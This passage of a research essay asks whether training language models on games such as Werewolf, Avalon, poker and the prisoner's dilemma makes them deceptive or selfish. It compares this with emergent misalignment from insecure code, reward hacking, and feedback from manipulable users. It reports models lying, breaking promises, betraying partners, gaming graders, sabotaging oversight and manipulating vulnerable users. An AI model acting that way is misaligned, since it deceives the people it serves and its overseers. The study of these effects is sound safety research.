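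This worked badly. In Avalon, where hidden traitors try to sabotage a series of missions, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In Werewolf, it reached about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, it finished close to where it began. The final result of a long conversation is a poor guide to which remarks helped, because a player's team may lose despite a clever lie or win despite a foolish one.

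More specific rewards worked better. In one experiment, the model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows the werewolf's identity and wants the others to condemn somebody innocent. The model picked an innocent target and earned reward when the other players voted for that target and spared the werewolf. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights increased the share of votes for its target by 28.7% between the first and last 20 training steps, and the werewolf's side won 48% more often. The other models gained less, and Qwen3-4B increased its target's share of votes by only 2.1%.

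As in Rescue the General, the model improved most clearly at misleading others when the researchers rewarded it for doing so. However, Zhang and colleagues measured this by how the other players voted, and did not count how many of the Minion's statements were false. They also did not test whether the model became less honest outside the game.

One role, the Assassin in Avalon, did improve when training rewarded only winning. If the traitors fail to stop the missions, their Assassin can still win by correctly naming Merlin, a loyal player who knows who the traitors are. A model trained only in this role learned to give short, agreeable answers during the missions and save its effort for the final guess. The researchers think most of what an Assassin says makes little difference to the result, so training didn't preserve it. That would explain the short answers even if the model wasn't trying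 to keep a low profile, as a spy would.

The same kind of training can make models better at catching liars. When the researchers trained all the honest villagers in nine-player Werewolf, rewarding them for identifying hidden roles and coordinating their votes, the villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained villagers then won between 72% and 96% of games against werewolves run by nine other models. The researchers warn that a system rewarded only for changing people's minds might become more persuasive without becoming more truthful. (They also describe one curve, for the DeepSeek model's guesses about roles in Avalon, as a placeholder for an unfinished run, so some of the figures may change.)

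### Models that lie without training on the game

To tell whether training on a game made a model lie more, we need to know how often it lied before. *Evolving Deception*, published in March 2026, shows how much this matters. Its agents compete for contracts, and each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. A client chooses between them based on what they say, and another model checks their claims against the profiles.

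After one session, each agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once, but its weights never changed. The figures below are averages over six models that had no instructions about whether deceit was allowed.

| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns that contain a false claim | 48% | 63% |
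| Sessions won | 6% | 37% |

Most of the lying in the right-hand column was there before the competition began. The rise in the share of false turns still matters, because it came with far more wins and nobody had asked for it. But the client could not check claims, so the contest rewarded exaggeration more reliably than most real markets would.

The same figures cast doubt on the finding that honest strategies could win if they used more forceful rhetoric. The paper measures this force by "deception intensity", the number of distinct false claims in a session. By this measure, Gemini agents given guidance to be honest made more than five such claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance. Either the measure captures something other than lying, or the winning agents that the paper counts as honest were lying.

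Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, told six commercial models to maximise their own earnings in a five-player game. They did not train the models or allow the instructions to be rewritten. Each round, every player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pool, which grows by 60% and is split equally among all five. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. A player who keeps all 20 while the other four contribute everything ends up with 45.6.

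In some versions, the players elect a manager who can reward or punish them. The researchers varied whether the manager drew a salary and whether players could see who had punished whom. They measured the number of private offers to trade favours for votes per 100 turns and the share of promises about contributions that players broke by a wide margin.

| Model | Offers, no salary | Offers, salary | Broken promises, open punishment | Broken promises, anonymous punishment |
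|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 | 0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.4% |

Claude and Qwen traded favours even without a salary, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that a salary turned five honest models into dealmakers. The researchers ran each version only five times and don't report how much the results varied, so differences of two or three points may be chance. The larger differences are less likely to be. Grok contributed in only 16% of its turns when it played without a manager or any means of communication, but it always contributed once a manager could punish it. Qwen also contributed much more under a manager, but it kept breaking promises.

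Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found similar differences in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, where populations of Claude agents kept cooperating while cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined. Each agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount given. The best-scoring half of each generation survived, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Only text passed from one generation to the next, so the models' weights stayed the same.

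In these three studies, a model's conduct changed when researchers changed its situation or its instructions. The models also differed from the start because their developers had trained them differently. That earlier training may have included some games, so the models are untrained controls only for the game in the experiment. Deceit that shows up in a game is therefore not evidence that game training caused it. To show that it did, researchers would have to test the same model before and after training, ideally alongside a copy trained for as long without any reward for misleading. Aitchison and colleagues came closest to this design, and found that the reward for deceit accounted for the difference in red.

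### Anecdotes and mental words

Even with a control, researchers can misread what they see. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some people thought she had invented a phrase. She may just have been naming the water and then the bird. Recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, later showed that he was often copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming repeats the mistakes of that period by relying too much on striking anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, and describing behaviour in words that assume human beliefs and desires.

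Several of the experiments on games are open to this criticism. Park and colleagues selected a few of CICERO's conversations and did not measure how often it deceived people or whether it did so more than human players. Seyedin and colleagues write of Claude's "political appetite", but they measured a number of messages. *Evolving Deception* goes further. Agents given guidance to deceive admitted to only about 70% of their false claims in some cases, and the paper infers that they were deceiving themselves to settle an inner conflict. A simpler explanation is that agents instructed to mislead people kept doing so when asked about their statements.

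The criticism has limits, though. One well-documented conversation can show that a system is able to deceive, though not how often it does so or why. Researchers can also measure deceit without guessing at anyone's thoughts, as Aitchison and colleagues did by tracking what blue players believed about the others' roles. And when the bidding agents had no guidance to deceive, they correctly identified all of their own false claims afterwards, so they were probably not just confused about what they could deliver.

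## Whether what is learned in a game carries over

A model that learned to deceive in a game would be dangerous elsewhere only if it kept the habit. Researchers know a good deal about whether skills transfer from games, but much less about whether habits such as lying or hoarding do. Skills and habits need not transfer together. The CoinRun agent, for example, still avoided obstacles but ran past the coin.

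### Agents that could not cope with small changes

For a long time, even skills hardly transferred. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious trained a standard RL system on Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The system played well, but it played badly once they raised the paddle slightly, a change that would hardly trouble a human player. It had apparently learned how to respond when the screen looked a certain way without learning that balls bounce off paddles.

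DeepMind's XLand project tried to address this in 2021 by training agents on about 700,000 different games, set in some 4,000 landscapes in a simulated three-dimensional world. A game might reward a player for standing near a purple ball or for staying out of a rival's sight. Games could be competitive or cooperative, depending on how the players' goals were related. The trained agents made at least some progress in nearly all the new games they were tested on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

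The games in XLand all shared the same physics, the same kinds of object and the same few movements. XLand agents could handle an unfamiliar game, which AlphaZero could not, but neither system had any way to do a task outside games, such as answering an email.

### From poker to mathematics

In a language model, by contrast, training on a game can affect everything else the model does. *SPIRAL* tested whether this effect is useful by training several models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation over resources, then giving them eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

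In each game, one network plays both sides. An instruction specifies which player it is, and on each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move. The rewards are again +1, 0 and −1. Training makes everything the winning side wrote, including its reasoning, more probable, and everything the losing side wrote less probable.

One difficulty is that the two seats are not equally good. In noughts and crosses, for example, the player who moves first has an advantage and will win some games without playing especially well. The researchers therefore keep a running average of the rewards, b, for each seat in each game, and judge every result against it:

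b ← λb + (1 − λ)R

advantage = R − b

Here R is the reward and λ is a number slightly below 1, so that b changes slowly. Suppose the first player has been averaging +0.3 and the second −0.3. A win then counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, for whom winning is harder. A loss counts as −1.3 for the first player and −0.7 for the second. When the researchers left out this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%.

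All five models improved with the adjustment. The table gives their average percentage scores on the eight tests. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 records of games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
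| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4, so nearly all of the gain came from a game in which good players must bluff. Training on poker probably helped because poker and maths share some methods. A model deciding whether to call a bet compares the average results of calling and folding, and probability questions often need the same arithmetic. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for such methods in the models' writing. Late in training, the models worked through cases one at a time in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, presumably because fewer maths problems call for it.

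The large gains all came from base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. A base model can fail a test because it rambles or ignores the required format, and many kinds of further training would help with that. The two models already trained to follow instructions gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. In games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model's average win rate rose from 18.7% to 59.5% after self-play, but an ordinary instruction-trained model won 57.6% of its games. Self-play may therefore have brought out some abilities that the base models already had.

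Getting better at winning was also not enough to produce the full improvement in reasoning. A model that trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than the self-play model's did. The researchers think the first model had found weaknesses in its one opponent and had little left to learn.

### What makes a skill transfer

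A model can also win with rules of thumb that are useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to discourage these by rewarding the quality of the model's reasoning as well as the result. They had GPT-4 read samples of play and give each game two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts as the game goes on. The advantage becomes

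adjusted advantage = φ × (game advantage) + 0.2ψ

A win that would normally count for 0.7 counts for 0.9 if the model reasoned in general terms and adapted to its opponent, earning 1 on both scores. If the model instead repeated a rule of thumb on every turn, earning scores of 0 and −1, the same win counts for −0.2, and training discourages that way of playing even though it worked.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a new method on the same three games as *SPIRAL*. Their model scored 60% on the mathematics test AMC-23, compared with 50% for the untrained model. A model they trained with the original method scored only 45%, although *SPIRAL* had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the drop from 50% to 45% is a difference of two questions. On a longer test with 500 questions, the new method beat the original by 76% to 71%. The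 new method also raised the model's score on a programming test by about 10 points over the untrained model, although none of the games involves writing code.

Li and colleagues asked whether games are better practice than other material. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, produced several sets of training text of equal size, and each student model learned from one of them. One set came from the three original games and another from the researchers' own larger collection. A third contained non-game problems, of which 43% were competition mathematics. The last used the larger collection but kept only the moves, with the teacher's reasoning removed. These are the average scores on 13 tests:

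| Student model | Untrained | Moves only | Non-game problems | Three games | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |

Training on the moves without the reasoning made every model much worse. The written analysis therefore seems to matter most for improving a model's reasoning, and copying good play is unlikely to explain the improvement. The scores don't prove that the moves had no value, because part of the drop probably came from teaching the models to answer without thinking first.

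Three of the four models scored higher after training on the larger collection of games than after training on the non-game problems, though by no more than 3.3 points. The fourth, Mistral-Nemo, scored 5.8 points higher after training on the non-game problems, and training on the three original games left it slightly worse than before. Variety also helped. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 59.1 after training on 4 families of games and 63.5 after training on the same number of records from 23 families. Beyond about 1,000 records, adding more from the same 29 families made little difference.

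Most of the improvement in this study came before the model was rewarded for winning. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17.0 points by imitating its teacher and another 2.4 by playing against itself. People who worry about game training usually worry about the reward for beating an opponent, which accounted for about an eighth of the total gain here. In *SPIRAL*, self-play produced the whole gain, so the proportion depends a good deal on what the model has learned beforehand.

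### General models that play well anyway

Skills can also move in the other direction, from ordinary work into games. The four Gemini 4 Argon agents that finished Minecraft in October 2026 had the same tools that they use for software work. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that their instructions about the game were one paragraph telling them to defeat the Ender Dragon and share the work as they liked. The agents played by writing programs, reading the text that each one returned before writing the next, and did not look at a screen or press keys.

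Some of the agents' successes plainly came from applying general knowledge. The dragon lives in another dimension, which players reach through a portal hidden underground. An Eye of Ender, a magical object, flies towards the portal when thrown. One agent threw two from different places, had a program record their flights, and calculated where the two lines would cross. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the room that held the portal.

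The agents also died 605 times, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. The final stage took nearly 14 of the 27 hours, and the dragon killed them 69 times. About 21 hours in, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

This was a single run on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage. The software library that connected the agents to the game gave them the exact position of nearby blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock. Gemini's training data also contained a great deal about Minecraft, so the run doesn't show that Gemini could master an unfamiliar game. Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon, but with help that Faldor and colleagues didn't add. One gave a Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made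 Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

SIMA 2, which DeepMind presented in 2025, plays more like a person, working from the image on the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Faldor and colleagues consider this much harder than playing through code. SIMA 2 is built on a Gemini model, which DeepMind trained on several commercial games to carry out instructions, such as finding a particular building, rather than to win. DeepMind then tested it on Minecraft tasks and in the Viking survival game ASKA, neither of which was part of its training, and in new worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. It could follow some instructions in all of them.

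These worlds were new to SIMA 2, but they were still virtual and had things to walk to and pick up, so the tests are weak evidence of how it would behave in an office. The training also gave it no general reason to deceive or hoard. A system rewarded for following instructions will learn to attack when told to, but that is a different danger from a general tendency to deceive or hoard.

Both systems make "game-trained" a less informative label than it used to be. AlphaStar could hardly have become good at StarCraft without training on it, so its skill was evidence of how it had been trained. A general model may play a game well because it has read about the game and can write programs. The label still has a definite meaning, but nobody can tell whether it applies by watching the system play.

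General models also vary in how much of their training comes from games. The term "game-trained" covers both a model that earned a hundredth of its reward from noughts and crosses and one that earned half of its reward by lying in Werewolf. Anyone assessing the danger would need to know how much of a model's training consisted of games and what those games rewarded. SIMA 2 was trained extensively on games, but that training is less relevant to fears about deceit than a short period of training to lie in Werewolf would be.

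### Better at finding liars than at lying

Persuasion and concealment are also capabilities, and they are more worrying than arithmetic. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on three social deduction games and tested them on three others. The models first learned to imitate the winners of games between stronger models. They then trained with RL against Gemma-3-27B, with a reward based only on whether they won or lost, apart from a penalty for replies the game could not parse. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 33% to 81% in the games it trained on and from 39% to 54% in the new ones. This was better than the result Zhang and colleagues got from rewarding only wins.

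When He and colleagues repeated the training, the gain in new games did not last. The win rate reached 51% early on and then fell to 38%, roughly where the untrained model had started. The researchers found that long training led to formulaic messages and rigid habits. They also entered the three models in a tournament of 17 games of different types. The models improved clearly at hidden-role games, and two also improved at bargaining, but none changed significantly at bluffing games.

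The same study allows a comparison between deceiving and detecting deceit. Each win rate for Qwen3-4B in the table covers all six games. The model never played against Qwen3.8-27B, one of its opponents here, during training.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
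| Hidden side, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

RL made the model better at finding hidden players, whichever opponent it faced. It also made the model much better at hiding from Gemma but no better at hiding from Qwen3.8, so the model seems to have learned to fool one particular opponent. Training against a wide range of opponents might well produce a more general ability to deceive, much as AlphaStar's league of rivals stopped its agents from relying on tricks that beat only one player.

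Research on negotiation also suggests that social skills transfer best to similar situations. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models in six environments, including haggling over a price and dividing up resources, and tested each model in the others. Transfer was substantial, and strongest between tasks with a similar structure. For some pairs of tasks, training on one helped with the other much more than the reverse.

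### Whether character carries over

None of these results shows that games change a model's character. A maths test gives a model no opportunity to cheat a rival, so a rise in score from 34.0 to 44.5 does not show whether the model's honesty changed. And a model that has become better at deceiving may be no more inclined to do it.

To test for a disposition, researchers train a model to win or mislead, then give it a chance to be selfish or dishonest outside the game. Such tests appear to be rare. In the most direct one, *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used RL to maximise a language model's score in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to betray its partner.

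They then compared the trained model with the version from before training on three other measures. The first was the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another who has no say. The second, Social Value Orientation, involves choosing between ways of dividing money. The third was a narcissism questionnaire covering the desire for admiration and hostility towards rivals. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic.

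This is evidence that a disposition can spread beyond the game in which a model learned it, but it did not spread very far. Two of the three measures are simple games about sharing money, and the third relies on the model's description of itself rather than its behavior. None of them tests whether the model would lie to a customer or sabotage a colleague's work.

The choice of opponent also strongly affects what a system learns. Suppose, for illustration, that two players who cooperate score 3 points each per round, a player who betrays a cooperator scores 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0, and two players who betray each other score 1 each. Over ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates, constant betrayal scores 50 points and constant cooperation scores 30. Against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant betrayal scores only 5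 + 9 × 1 = 14, while constant cooperation still scores 30. Training against the first partner would therefore teach a system to betray, and training against the second would teach it to cooperate, even though the rules are the same.

Developers can also directly choose what a model learns from a game. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used the same version of the prisoner's dilemma to train GPT-4o to copy the choices of either a purely self-interested player or a player with moral motives.

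Without such care, training tends to make models selfish. Language models start out fairly cooperative, having picked up the habit from human writing and from their training as assistants. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary RL still made them opportunistic in games where individual and group interests conflict. That result concerns behaviour inside the games. Together with the work of Jiao and colleagues, it makes it reasonable to worry that selfishness carries over to other settings, though the evidence comes from very few experiments.

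Methods that make reasoning more transferable could conceivably add to this worry. The grader used by Feng and colleagues gives more credit to general principles than to remarks about particular cards, so a grader of this kind might score "hide your weaknesses whenever it helps" above "bet with the jack". The researchers tested their models on mathematics, general knowledge, programming and other games. Those tests would not show whether a model had become more likely to hide its weaknesses.

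### Why a comparison group matters

Comparing a model only with its earlier self can be misleading, as an experiment that didn't involve games shows. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) asked the language model Qwen 2.5 32B to read 400 blog posts and argue for its best guess at each writer's gender. It argued for the wrong answer 29% of the time. The researchers trained some copies of the model on true answers and others on false but plausibly argued ones, then tested all of them on unrelated questions.

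One test used 90 questions about subjects the Chinese government censors, on which the original model sometimes repeated the official line. Four of the trained versions did so about 14 percentage points less often, whether they had been trained on true or false answers. Without the copies trained on true answers, the researchers might have concluded that learning falsehoods makes a model more honest. Similarly, a model that becomes more selfish after playing a game may be reacting partly to the extra training itself. Training a copy for just as long against a partner who retaliates would help to show how much of the change comes from the extra training.

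Africa and Pfau also tried to teach a model something closer to deliberate lying. They selected 34 persuasive false answers and used a probe of the model's internal activity to check whether it had the right answer available. The probe recovered the writer's true gender 74% of the time. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more likely to repeat the official Chinese line but had no effect on a separate test of lying under pressure. Other narrow training has had much broader effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after training on one narrow kind of it, in models that were rewarded for wrong answers and played no games.

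The weak result on lying is only partly reassuring about games. Africa and Pfau suspect that a general disposition to deceive may require a reward that depends on the outcome, successful concealment over a long period, and private information that the model can exploit. Their own training mostly lacked these conditions, but a hidden-role game comes close to meeting them. A werewolf knows something the villagers do not, has to conceal it for the whole game, and wins only if the concealment works.

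Researchers can already test whether deception or restraint learned in such a game carries over by using AI-LieDar, a set of conversations outside any game in which an AI assistant has an incentive to conceal bad news. A study by He and colleagues included it for this purpose, although the study's main findings concern the games themselves. But the models in the study learned to play both as hidden players and as members of the majority, so they practiced both lying and exposing lies, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model only as a werewolf and another, for just as long, only as a villager, and then compare how often each conceals the bad news.

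## How game training compares with training on other tasks

Even if a model trained only to play a werewolf concealed more bad news than one trained only to play a villager, games would be a special danger only if other training had less effect on honesty. Researchers have studied other training in more depth, and some of it changes models a great deal.

### A model that learned to write unsafe code

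In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which was the original case of emergent misalignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model suggested that a bored user take random expired medications and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

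Training on secure code did not have this effect, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on insecure code presented as educational did not either. Showing a flaw to a student who asked to see it is helpful, but slipping the same flaw into a customer's program betrays the customer. The model therefore seems to have learned more from the betrayal than from the code.

The effect is less common than the headlines suggested. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point this out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and report a much larger test. They trained 12 open models on secure code and, separately, on insecure code. Each trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another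 model scored the results from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). For example, given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code in one run, and 4.42 points lower in another. Qwen3-235B scored about 1 point lower in both runs. Three more models changed significantly in only one of their two runs, and the other seven showed no consistent effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the only models that changed in both runs, each have more than 200 billion weights. Researchers usually use far smaller language models, such as Qwen3-4B, for game training, so larger models might not stay honest after game training even if these smaller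 ones do.

The models also learned most of the skill before they became detectably misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps, when Schreiber and Goldstein could not yet detect any misalignment. Across the seven runs that led to misalignment, stopping before it was detectable preserved 93% of the skill on average, but only 75% in one run. A small effect could have escaped detection at that point, and a developer has to keep testing the model during training to know when to stop.

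Stopping training early would be harder in self-play. A model that can already write insecure code has little more to learn from further examples. But a Go system trained by self-play faces an opponent that keeps improving, so there is no obvious point at which the system has learned the task.

### Rewards for wrong answers and for cheating

Betley and colleagues trained their model to imitate examples. Game training usually relies on rewards, which carry much less information because a single number doesn't show a model how to misbehave. But rewards can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in many of these cases, and the effect was stronger in a version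 that had never had safety training.

Few developers would reward wrong answers on purpose, but many accidentally reward cheating, for example with badly written tests. Researchers have run several studies on how this affects models, with conflicting results.

*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), found that learning to game a task can cause emergent misalignment even when the training examples are harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein add that the effect was weak or absent in two of the smaller models. OpenAI's researchers studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight, but no broad misalignment.

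Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) reported worse behavior. The company trained a model on the kind of coding tasks it uses to train its products, and the model misbehaved both on safety tests and in realistic work as an agent. Remedies that helped included more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but is less likely to associate cheating with betrayal. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, although suitable prompts could bring much of it back.

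In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, it cheated on all sorts of graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, it would help with such things if the prompt told it that a grader would score its answer and the grader was plainly visible.

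Games are graded tasks too, so a model might learn from them to do anything for a score, but only where it sees one. Such a model would be more likely to misbehave as a company's agent with a monthly sales target, which resembles a score, than when a person asks it for medical advice.

Astral Codex Ten also reports that the blogger Nostalgebraist suggested quick habits, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from training to everyday use, while long plans appear only where they are useful. If so, a habit of exaggerating in single replies would carry over from games more easily than a plan to deceive people over many turns. The suggestion is based on one person's experience of using two models for everyday work.

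### Training to please users and audiences

Training on people's approval can also teach models harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues (2025) trained models on users' yes-or-no feedback. Some users were "gameable", meaning they approved of answers that were bad for them, and the models learned to identify these users and manipulate or deceive them. This happened even when few users were gameable, and filtering the training data for safety did not prevent it.

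In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, in modified versions of three of these environments to find out which models are most at risk. Half the simulated users in each environment were gameable. One, an aspiring fashion model, wanted to hear that smoking is a sensible way to stay thin, and the trained chatbot told her to "Go for it!"

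The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size. A correlation of 1 would mean the gap always grew with size, and −1 that it always shrank.

| Environment | Correlation between size and harm |
|---|---|
| A life coach talks to users about their problems | −0.84 |
| A general chatbot advises users who are considering something harmful | +0.81 |
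| A chatbot answers political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches and more harmful in the other two settings. Further experiments traced the reversal to details such as the model's assigned role and whether the instructions stated a user's weaknesses or the model had to infer them from the user's writing. If changes this small can reverse the effect of size, "game" is probably too broad a category to predict much. Training the same model on two versions of Werewolf with different instructions might have opposite effects.

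Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether standard safety tests, taken before training, predicted the harm. Most did not, including the MACHIAVELLI set of text adventures. Its correlations with the harm were +0.13, −0.05 and −0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with 11 models. A model's conduct in those stories therefore predicted poorly how training with rewards would change its behavior elsewhere.

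Researchers did find that models have some natural protection against learning harmful behavior when they train only on their own answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 160 attempts. If training compares five attempts at a time, that answer has only about a 3% chance of appearing in each comparison, and training can't reward an answer that never appears. Williams and colleagues used a method that picked the best and worst conversations from a batch of 160, so training could more easily reward a rare harmful strategy. The protection is likely to be weak in social deduction games, where a model is told to play the impostor. The 18 models that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested in *Among Us* lied readily without any training on the game.

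The experiments by El and Zou are the closest match to a competitive game. Only one of two sales pitches could win, which makes the contest zero-sum, though unlike poker it had no rule that permitted bluffing.

The competition made the models better at persuading people. In a test with human readers, the trained Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's 520 times out of 925. Llama's rate of misrepresentation also rose, from 2.28% to 2.60%. With the same training method, false claims in Qwen's election messages rose from 5.70% to 7.23%. El and Zou tested each model on new products, candidates and news stories, but the job was the same as in training, so the results don't show whether the models became less honest at other tasks.

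### What makes a habit spread

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model learns to write as many kinds of character from its training text, and training it on bad answers strengthens a bad character. The OpenAI researchers looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better.

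Models can also pick up a broad character from harmless examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a study, also described by Astral Codex Ten, in which models that learned outdated names for birds unexpectedly began to answer as if they lived in the 19th century. The same review cites evidence that adopting a broad character is easier for a model than learning one narrow behaviour.

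Training on games could be safer than training on other tasks that reward lying. A player who bluffs in Werewolf is following the rules, so a model trained to bluff may take on the character of a keen party-game player rather than a fraudster. Presenting insecure code as educational and telling a model that cheating is allowed both reduced the spread of bad behaviour, and the rules of a game might have the same effect.

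The protection can't be complete, though. Jiao and colleagues trained a model on a prisoner's dilemma, where the rules allow betrayal, and it still became more selfish in other games about money. The permission may also be less clear to a model than to a person. If training consists of thousands of negotiations that happen to reward lying, there may be nothing to mark them as a game.

The effect of training on a habit also depends on how common the habit is at the start. In Geodesic's toy model, training strengthens a motive in proportion to its frequency times its advantage, which is how much better than average it scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same product to predict the behaviour of real language models, and its predictions were more accurate than those based on starting frequency alone.

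Invented numbers can show how this applies to lying. A model repairing programs might misreport its work in 2% of attempts, with an average advantage of 1.5 because its reviewer is careless. The product is 0.03. In Werewolf, it might lie in 60% of its games as a werewolf, with an average advantage of only 0.3, which gives 0.18. Training would strengthen lying six times as fast in the game, even though the average advantage is smaller, because the model lies far more often there. However, the report's developers used such predictions to remove mild habits, such as unnecessary formatting, and the formula doesn't cover whether a habit spreads to other tasks.

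Good behavior learned in one kind of task can also carry over to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports an experiment in which OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations. These conversations made up a small share of its RL training, but the model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception and reward hacking. A cooperative game that rewards players for keeping promises might have similar benefits.

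### Learning to please the grader

A model trained on many tasks might also learn to seek approval from whatever scores it, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model with that goal usually behaves the same way as one whose goal is to do the task well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of its developer by changing what the model believes about them. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

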